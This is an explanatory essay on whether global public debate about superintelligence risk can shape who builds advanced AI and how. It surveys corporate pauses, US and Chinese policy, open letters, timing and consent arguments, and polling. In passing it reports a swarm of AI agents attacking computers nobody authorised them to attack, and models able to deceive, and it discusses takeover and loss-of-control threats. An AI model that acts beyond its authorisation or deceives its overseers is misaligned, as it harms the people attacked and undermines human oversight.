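# Can a global public discussion of superintelligence risk shape how, and by whom, advanced AI is built?

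## What is superintelligence, and who now decides how it is built?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligent system would also do better research than the best chemists and write better software than the best engineers. As of early December 2026 it remains hypothetical, though some people who build AI write as if it were close. OpenAI sets out principles "as we look ahead to superintelligence", and the US government broadcaster VOA reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November.

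People who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously disagree about who should have a say in it. Some want the public and the world's governments to debate it before anyone builds it. Others answer that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, will determine what happens whatever the public thinks. A third group proposes that cooperating states share the technology, so that fewer of them have reason to race, meaning to go faster or take less care for fear that a rival will get there first. Public discussion here means open debate that includes people outside the developers and security agencies, whether in an election campaign or at a UN meeting. Whether it can change anything depends a good deal on who makes the decisions now.

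### Some terms

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are clear examples. Each released flagship models within the same ten days of November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own announcements. The Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same period.

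Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called model weights, until the model's outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Customers do not get a copy of the weights for any of the November models that TecAdmin lists. They send questions over the internet, and the company runs the model on its machines and sends back answers, so it can still refuse a request or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control permanently.

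Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, usually counted in arithmetic operations. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need less than twelve days. Would-be regulators are interested in compute because a large training run needs a building full of scarce hardware and a great deal of electricity.

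Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster. Suppose a developer needs twelve months to build its next generation of models, and each generation halves the time to the one after. The gaps are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 24 months. Real research would not follow the series to its end, because experiments take chips and time however clever the researcher is, and each gain may be harder to find than the last. If AI's help only makes up for the rising difficulty, progress stays at a steady pace. The worrying cases are between that steady pace and the infinite series, where several years' worth of progress happens in one year.

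People use this last term differently, so they can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the process has begun. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, applies it to AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and says that the process, in this looser sense, is starting to happen across the industry.

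### The other meaning of "super intelligence"

The US government now uses the word differently. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), points out that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, so it covers ordinary software. The order places no duties on private parties. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact.

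Using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general can confuse public debate. VOA reported that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using "SI", but that agreement concerns AI of any sort, including the kind armies already have. The spelling doesn't show which meaning is intended, since VOA prints some of Trump's remarks on AI policy with "superintelligence" as one word. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethicist at the University of Melbourne, told the BBC that the label exaggerates what AI can do at present, a remark that The Week repeats in *'Artificial' or 'super'?*. A voter who tells a pollster that she opposes "super intelligence" might be rejecting a chatbot or a machine that outthinks everyone alive, and the argument over whether to build superintelligence is about the second.

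### How far AI has come

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mint reports in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Volunteers compiled the code, confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran several independent checkers on the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities a day after the release, certifies the result.

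This puts AI at the very top of one field, which is far short of essentially all fields. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because software can check whether a formal proof is valid, and no comparable check exists for a foreign policy or a medical diagnosis. Still, Alpöge said he was publishing a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, so people can now have a correct result that its human author does not yet fully understand.

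The most detailed outside study of AI doing AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, compute and staffing data, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Their main estimate, quoted in the Indian Express, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this change, and they attribute most of the current acceleration to AI.

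Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, yet the models improved only about twice as fast as before. Either the employees overestimated their gains, which would not be surprising in informal Slack polls, or something other than their labour determines how fast the models improve.

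For now, people are still involved in developing AI. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that, in METR's view, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He adds that METR thinks the pace of development could, by default, increase further.

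### Who decides now

The executives of a few companies decide from week to week how advanced AI is built. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. These small gaps limit what any one executive can achieve by delaying. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

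Outsiders know even less. METR's researchers learned of three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Public debate about the newest model on sale may therefore be about technology that is already out of date. Investors also have a stake, which grew when Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November.

Two governments could overrule these companies. The United States has the most leverage because all three leading developers are American, but so far it has mostly asked for their cooperation. An order Trump signed in June encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts specified 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). The White House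 Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a voluntary agreement covering internal controls and audits. Within the administration, a "Super Intelligence Force" has the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

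Congress could replace requests with law. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Both majorities fall short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, so a binding law needs either the president's consent or the votes of many Republicans.

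The Chinese government has authority over Alibaba and the other Chinese developers, and its 2023 rules require many providers of public generative AI services to pass a security assessment before launch. It also has a near-veto over any worldwide agreement. If Amodei's estimate of the gap is right, an agreement without China would leave out developers who are at most about a year behind.

Chip suppliers also have influence. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and American officials decide which chips it may sell to China. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since halted shipments to China of the H200, the chip at the centre of the dispute. Developers can also rent chips, and on 16 November the department issued an interim rule against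 Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia and the administration also influence each other's decisions. The administration agreed to the H200 sales after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and when Huang resigned this November, Trump lobbied the company's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days later.

Utilities, state regulators and town councils can affect where AI data centers run, how soon and at what price, because the centers need electricity and land. They have no say over what a developer trains a model to do.

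### What there is to decide

"Should we build it?" combines three questions that can have different answers. One is whether and when anyone should build superintelligence. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on large training runs until a federal review process is working. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for pacing, which means slowing capability gains enough for safety work to keep up.

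A separate decision is which safeguards to require. Amodei's proposals include mandatory testing and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. It also wants limits, which could loosen over time, on how far superintelligence exceeds people. These limits also bear on whether to build superintelligence at all, since a low enough limit would rule it out.

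The remaining question is who builds superintelligence and who controls it afterwards. It could be one company, several competitors, a government or a group of states. Good safeguards do not settle this, because a perfectly obedient system controlled by a few people would leave everyone else at their mercy. The answers to these questions constrain one another. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that authoritarian states must not build superintelligence first will reject any halt that binds only democracies. But debate might well change one decision without changing the others. For instance, an audit law could improve safeguards without affecting when superintelligence is built.

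### How talk could reach a decision

The most familiar route is through elections and law. Voters choose candidates partly on AI, candidates respond, legislators pass a statute and an agency enforces it. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but this is evidence only of the first step. Showing that the whole route works would require an enforced rule that makes a developer do something it would not otherwise have done, and a record linking that rule to pressure from voters.

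Companies can also change course without a law, because employees, recruits, customers and investors follow the debate. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and he has an interest in telling this story. Stronger evidence would be a costly change, such as a delayed training run, that can be traced through internal documents or the people involved to outside criticism or staff pressure. Anthropic's six-week delay is costly, but Amodei explains it only as holding the company to a higher standard, so his account does not show that public debate caused it.

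When governments bargain with each other, public opinion at home can push leaders towards a deal or make a concession politically easier. Evidence of this influence would be a written agreement that changes what developers train or deploy, that someone other than the party under inspection can check, and that negotiators reached partly because of public demand. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions does not meet this standard. Bessent described it on television, but no written statement from the talks includes it.

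Finally, local people can deny data centres the sites and power they need. American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in November and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to tracking that Landes cites. Voters were mostly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Such votes could slow the development of superintelligence even if voters don't have it in mind, but only if a developer trains later, or with less compute, because it could not get sites or power, and not if it simply builds the data centre in the next county.

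## Why do some argue that the public must debate it now?

Much of the case for debating superintelligence now comes from a worry that little time is left for elections, laws and treaties, which are slow. How serious that worry is depends on how fast AI improves. Another part of the case is that a few companies have no right to gamble with everyone's lives without asking them, which would hold even if AI improved slowly. Open letters and speeches often combine these arguments, but a person can accept either one and reject the other.

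### The argument from timing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city council could easily have kept cars out of the centre in 1905, but had little reason to. By 1965 it had many reasons to, but the suburbs were full of people who could not get to work without a car.

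Applied to superintelligence, the argument goes like this:

1. People can steer a technology most easily before its effects are plain.
2. If AI comes to do most AI research, very little time may pass between unmistakable warning signs and superintelligence.
3. Governments take years to pass laws, and often longer to reach agreements with their rivals.
4. So governments that wait for unmistakable signs will probably act too late, and the debate that comes before any law should start now.

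Collingridge's dilemma is also a reason to be wary of acting early, because early rules rest on guesses. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic believed AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but could not tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risk. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers would know more later. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, including a government power to block the release of a dangerous model.

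This difficulty does not defeat the argument, because its conclusion is only that the public should debate now, and a debate held on poor information commits nobody to a bad law. Collingridge's own advice, to prefer decisions that people can correct later, also strengthens the argument. Most bad technology policy can be corrected, though with some loss. People might not be able to regain control of a superintelligent system that escaped its developers, and they cannot recall a model's weights once published.

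The claim about speed needs more support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, argues that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in ten years, perhaps starting before 2030. At ten times the usual pace, a law that took three years to pass would arrive after thirty years' worth of ordinary change. The measured evidence is much weaker. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have lately improved about twice as fast as before, far short of ten times, and the estimate covers only one company's benchmark scores.

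### How soon is "now"?

The most alarmed forecasters think there is almost no time left to act. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, says that Congress has "maybe a year" left, according to Common Dreams. Amodei wrote in June that we will probably have "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in another year or two if AI keeps improving with added computing power as it has for a decade. Such AI might not be superintelligent, but it would be close.

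Other forecasters care more about how long the transition lasts than when it begins. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that Vice President Vance read. In July, they and four co-authors published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so"; Larsen fears that on the present course it would take only a year (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

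People in the industry used to forecast longer timelines. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years.

Sceptics mostly doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and they don't predict when it will arrive. Cole Donovan, a longtime supporter of fusion energy, thinks the talk of imminent superintelligence sounds like a familiar sales pitch. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) points out that nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence, or whether today's chips and models are the right technology for one. He also called the models "bad at math", a judgment that looks poor a year later, after the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. His better point is that even a superintelligent system would need accurate observations of the world before it could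 solve the world's problems. The Riemann result does not answer this point, because a mathematical proof needs no such observations.

How urgent the debate is depends on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose it takes three years to get from a serious debate to an enforced rule. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, the debate should have started in 2025. If it arrives in 2033, the debate can start as late as 2030, and if it arrives in 2050, there is no need to hurry. On the shortest forecasts, an ordinary democratic debate is already too late. People who make those forecasts therefore need some way to slow development first, which is one reason Amodei and Kokotajlo both argue for buying time.

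Nobody knows which forecast of superintelligence is right, so it makes sense to compare the consequences of debating it too early and too late. A debate held fifteen years early wastes effort and attention, but one held a year late could be useless. Unless the short forecasts are very unlikely, this is a reason to start early, even for people who don't believe superintelligence is a year away.

### The argument from consent

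The other argument is about permission:

1. Superintelligence could kill everyone, or leave everyone at the mercy of the system or of whoever controls it.
2. Nobody can opt out of this risk, including people who never use AI.
3. It is wrong to impose a grave risk on people who have had no say in the matter.
4. A company's executives, investors and customers cannot give permission on everyone else's behalf.
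5. So no company should build superintelligence until the public has had a say.

Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median answer in a survey of AI researchers was about 10%. These figures are opinions, and nobody has a method for checking them, but the case for public debate does not depend on their accuracy. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and people might reasonably want to be consulted about a risk of that size. Superintelligence could also be dangerous without rebelling. The Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a "human takeover" by the people who control superintelligence among the dangers.

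The third premise is unclear about what counts as having "had a say". If every person must agree, the premise also forbids coal plants and airlines, since both endanger people who never consented. A commenter on one blog post about the subject asked whether the public had ever agreed in advance to any technology, from fire to mobile phones. The usual answer is that people accept such risks through their governments, which license power stations and can close them. That works tolerably well when the danger stops near the border. The danger from superintelligence would not, so American voters, who are about 4% of humanity, would be accepting a risk for the other 96%. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) makes the radical proposal that a citizens' assembly, independent of both the developers and national governments, should set the pace.

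Delaying advanced AI can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People who are ill today have not consented to wait for treatments that advanced AI might find, just as they have not consented to the risk of building it. Many opponents of superintelligence reply that narrower AI tools could find the same treatments. If they are right, waiting would do much less harm, but nobody has shown that they are. The consent argument therefore supports the public's claim to take part in the decision, but it does not establish that the public should oppose building advanced AI.

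This argument also sets no deadline. Permission only has to come before superintelligence is built, so someone who expects it in 2060 can accept every premise and feel no urgency. The case for a public debate now depends on the argument about timing.

### Who has made the case

OpenAI was an early advocate of public debate. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), the company hoped for "a global conversation" about how to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI generally smarter than humans, and how to share the benefits and access fairly. It also wanted public consultation on major decisions. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on "the bounds and defaults for AI systems", but admitted that they did not know how to arrange this.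 Three days later OpenAI announced *Democratic inputs to AI*, a programme of ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting people decide what rules AI systems should follow.

OpenAI asked the world how AI should behave and who should benefit, but Altman and his colleagues had already decided for themselves that somebody should build superintelligence. They wrote that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might not even work, and concluded that "we have to get it right".

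The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, disputed that decision. Its open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter makes the consent argument in one sentence: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important at some point, and the signatories, who now number 31,810, replied that the point had come.

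In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Signing was easy because it committed them to no particular action.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, goes further by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build the technology safely and keep it controllable, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Because both conditions must hold, either scientists' doubts about safety or public opposition would be enough to keep the prohibition in place. This is the only one of these documents that makes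 the public's agreement a condition of going ahead. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, gave the reason in a remark quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." The Statement does not specify whose buy-in counts or how to measure it. The number of signatures is also unclear, since the institute has given both 71,390 and 134,015 on its websites.

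The Future of Life Institute describes the Statement's purpose as creating "common knowledge" of opposition to a rush towards superintelligence, which means that everybody knows about the opposition and knows that everybody else knows. Senators who privately fear superintelligence may all keep quiet because each wrongly thinks she is alone. A public list of names can show them that others share their fear, even if it changes nobody's mind about superintelligence.

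Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, thought the Statement counterproductive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the dispute from the signatories' side in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball argued that any real prohibition would need a global body with dangerous powers, and that a ban lasting until someone proves superintelligence safe could block the research needed to prove it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that rules on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He is right, and legislators drafting a ban on superintelligence would have to address this difficulty from the start. The objection is weaker against a petition, which is meant to show how many people want such a ban drafted.

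By 2026, people inside the AI companies were demanding more time. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The count soon reached 1,224. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By the timing argument, engineers should build these tools before anyone needs to stop.

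Amodei went further in September, giving two reasons why he now wanted slower progress. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to hijack machines across the whole internet. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they could verify its safety practices. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

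In the same essay, he explains why he thinks the 2023 pause letter came too early. It was unclear then what anyone would do with the extra time. Studying the dangers of advanced AI in the models of 2023 was, he writes, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of Collingridge's dilemma, Amodei thinks the right moment comes when there is something to study and still time to act on it. Public debate is a small part of his case. He writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and counts more time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing, but he does not make the pace depend on what the public decides.

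Wang's essay of 22 November cited the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as evidence that AI models will be clever enough to automate all AI research, which he argued is much less intellectually demanding. In *Superintelligence is arriving*, Raj (2026) quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". The gap in experimentation weakens his argument more than he acknowledges, because AI research, unlike a formal proof, depends on experiments.

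Wang's more original claim was that his own industry was guilty of "lazy thinking" in assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left. He doubted that people could keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, and he rejected any "handover" of society to AI. A day later he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

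Expansión noted in *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) that Wang named no specific changes. It contrasted him with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed hours earlier that laboratories set common limits based on how well their researchers can understand and supervise their models. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang did not suggest that Meta should slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian thought the obvious course was to stop training new frontier models, negotiate with China and "deliberate broadly about how to proceed".

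Some campaigners are no longer waiting for AI companies to act. According to Scott (2026) in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI and a signatory of the Statement, has written an open letter asking employees of frontier developers to consider leaving.

### Is it too early, or a distraction?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get most of their information through AI. Other sceptics in the same report say that doomsday talk distracts from the harms AI already causes, and may lead to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. James O'Sullivan makes a similar argument about present harms in "The Politics of Superintelligence", a December 2025 essay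 in the magazine *Noema*. Donovan argues that believing superintelligence will soon solve climate change gives people an excuse to stop paying for the slow work of solving it themselves.

Debate about superintelligence does not appear to have crowded out nearer concerns this autumn, although legislators have limited time and hours spent on extinction can't be spent on facial recognition. When Americans voted on data centres in November, after months of warnings from the people who build AI, they were mostly thinking about electricity bills and noise. Many of the remedies also overlap. A duty to report serious incidents would help someone worried about fraud this year as much as someone worried about extinction.

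LeCun's worry is also a poor reason to avoid the subject. Who controls AI is one of the main questions a public debate about superintelligence would have to settle, and people who think it absurd that machines could take over may still care a great deal about whether a company could.

People who think that superintelligence is many years off could still lose something from a ban on it, although Mowshowitz argues that they would lose nothing in the meantime. Regulators can't recognise superintelligence before it exists, so they need a stand-in, such as the amount of compute used in training. The bill from Sanders and Casar sets a limit of 10²⁵ operations, which is low enough to restrict ordinary models that nobody mistakes for superintelligence. This gives sceptics a good reason to oppose a low threshold, but much less reason to oppose a discussion of where the threshold should be.

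### Can the warning start the race?

In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Politicians who hear that the winner will dominate the world start to treat the technology as a contest. They become less willing to share safety research with a rival and more willing to cut corners, and the rival sees this and does the same.

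Warnings about superintelligence carry this risk because they claim both that it would be enormously powerful and that its makers might lose control of it. A leader who believes both claims has a reason to hold back, but one who believes only the first has a reason to hurry. President Trump stresses the importance of beating China, and the warnings of the past three years have not led him to drop that aim. Advocates of caution sometimes add to the problem. Amodei, for example, presents pacing partly as a way to buy time without giving up America's lead, which is unlikely to reassure readers in Beijing.

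Avoiding public discussion would not help much now. Companies name whole divisions after superintelligence, and the US and Chinese governments already treat AI as a matter of national power, so the people best placed to race already know what they could gain. Campaigners can still affect whether the public hears more about that gain or about the danger. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the Statement, describes the danger in terms that a nationalist could accept, saying that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something that it cannot control. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup, told Common Dreams that China is also worried about existential risk, and that giving up early on international policy is "a loser attitude". It is less clear whether Beijing is worried enough to accept limits, and McKee-Reid offers no evidence on this.

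### Do the companies get to pick their regulator?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks this hardly matters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. In his view, every proposal would benefit Anthropic, largely by requiring its rivals to adopt tests and audits it already carries out. Karpf is scathing about the comparison with banks, where supervisors sit alongside employees because the state requires it and can levy ruinous fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill remind him more of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

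Amodei answers part of this. He wants governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and in his June essay he proposes letting a government block any model that fails its tests, including Anthropic's. That goes beyond self-regulation, but he limits the blocking power to four kinds of risk, and a company that drafts the list of risks has much influence over what its regulator will never examine. The list omits job losses and the concentration of power, which worry many voters more than biological weapons do. OpenAI's 2023 grants similarly let the public comment on how AI systems should behave, on terms that OpenAI had set.

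Karpf's criticism undermines a debate led by chief executives, but it doesn't support having less debate, since companies and officials would then write the rules between themselves. If he is right, people with no stake in the industry should choose the questions. Karpf points to the Federal Trade Commission, which could already hold companies liable for harm their products do. Fithian wants democratic government to set the agenda. Both would hear from the companies without letting them run the debate.

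### Does publicity turn the issue partisan?

People sometimes take a position because their opponents hold the opposite one, so a cause can lose support because of who backs it. Political scientists call this negative polarisation. Ball has warned that it could happen to AI safety. Mowshowitz takes the warning seriously but rejects the idea that people who fear extinction should therefore keep quiet and work only on small reforms.

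His experience supports Ball more than he might like. He declined to sign the 2023 pause letter but was glad at the time that it existed, which he now calls a mistake. He says the letter weakened the more careful one-sentence statement that followed in May, and that opponents have used it for years "as a club" against anyone who raises the dangers of advanced AI. This is one man's judgement, but he shares the signatories' fears.

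The Future of Life Institute evidently learned from the episode. It launched the Statement on Superintelligence with signatures from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* fairly described the signatories as a bipartisan coalition.

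A year later, the loudest demands in Congress come from one side. Sanders responded to Wang's essay by calling on "the new Democratic majority" to stop the greed of "Big Tech oligarchs" and ban superintelligence, and the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari also called for a ban. Common Dreams, which reported both appeals, added its own appeal to readers to help beat back "the forces of fascism". This language may rally people who already agree, but a ban still needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes, and every speech that turns it into a Democratic cause makes both harder to get.

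## What do people in different countries want?

A senator who wonders whether a ban on superintelligence would win votes will probably look at the polls first. In many polls over the past year, most Americans have consistently said that AI is developing too fast. It is less clear what they want their government to do about it, and even less clear what people in China or India want.

### How fast should AI go?

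The AP-NORC Center, which conducts polls with the Associated Press, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The center recruits its panel by random sampling, so the result deserves more trust than one from a poll of volunteers. Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", as did 54% of Republicans, even though President Trump opposes a slowdown.

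Other pollsters got similar answers. In May, 71% told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The February figures in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) are more informative because they include people who were unsure. Pew found 63% for "too quickly", 19% for "about the right pace", 2% for "too slowly" and 16% unsure. In the AP-NORC poll, 27% chose "about right", as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports, and the three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody was undecided. Since the share saying "too fast" is nearly the same in both polls, undecided people seem mostly to say that the pace is fine when pressed, though some opinions may also have changed in the seven months between the polls.

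People who think AI is moving too fast may favor different remedies. In *Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News reports that most of the 2,051 people it polled from 16 to 18 September wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But a week earlier, a Common Dreams headline had announced strong support for Sanders and Casar's bill (*68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). Both results can be right. Someone who wants ordinary AI to keep improving but never wants superintelligence would support the bill's ban on it but not the moratorium on large training runs. A single question about the whole bill can't show how many people hold that view.

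### Should anyone build superintelligence?

The Future of Life Institute commissioned the most detailed survey on this question before launching its Statement on Superintelligence. The American firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), uses "superhuman AI" for systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the meaning of superintelligence here.

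Sixty-four per cent of the sample did not want anyone to build superhuman AI under current conditions. This includes 30% who thought nobody should ever build it and 34% who would allow it once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Another 16% were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

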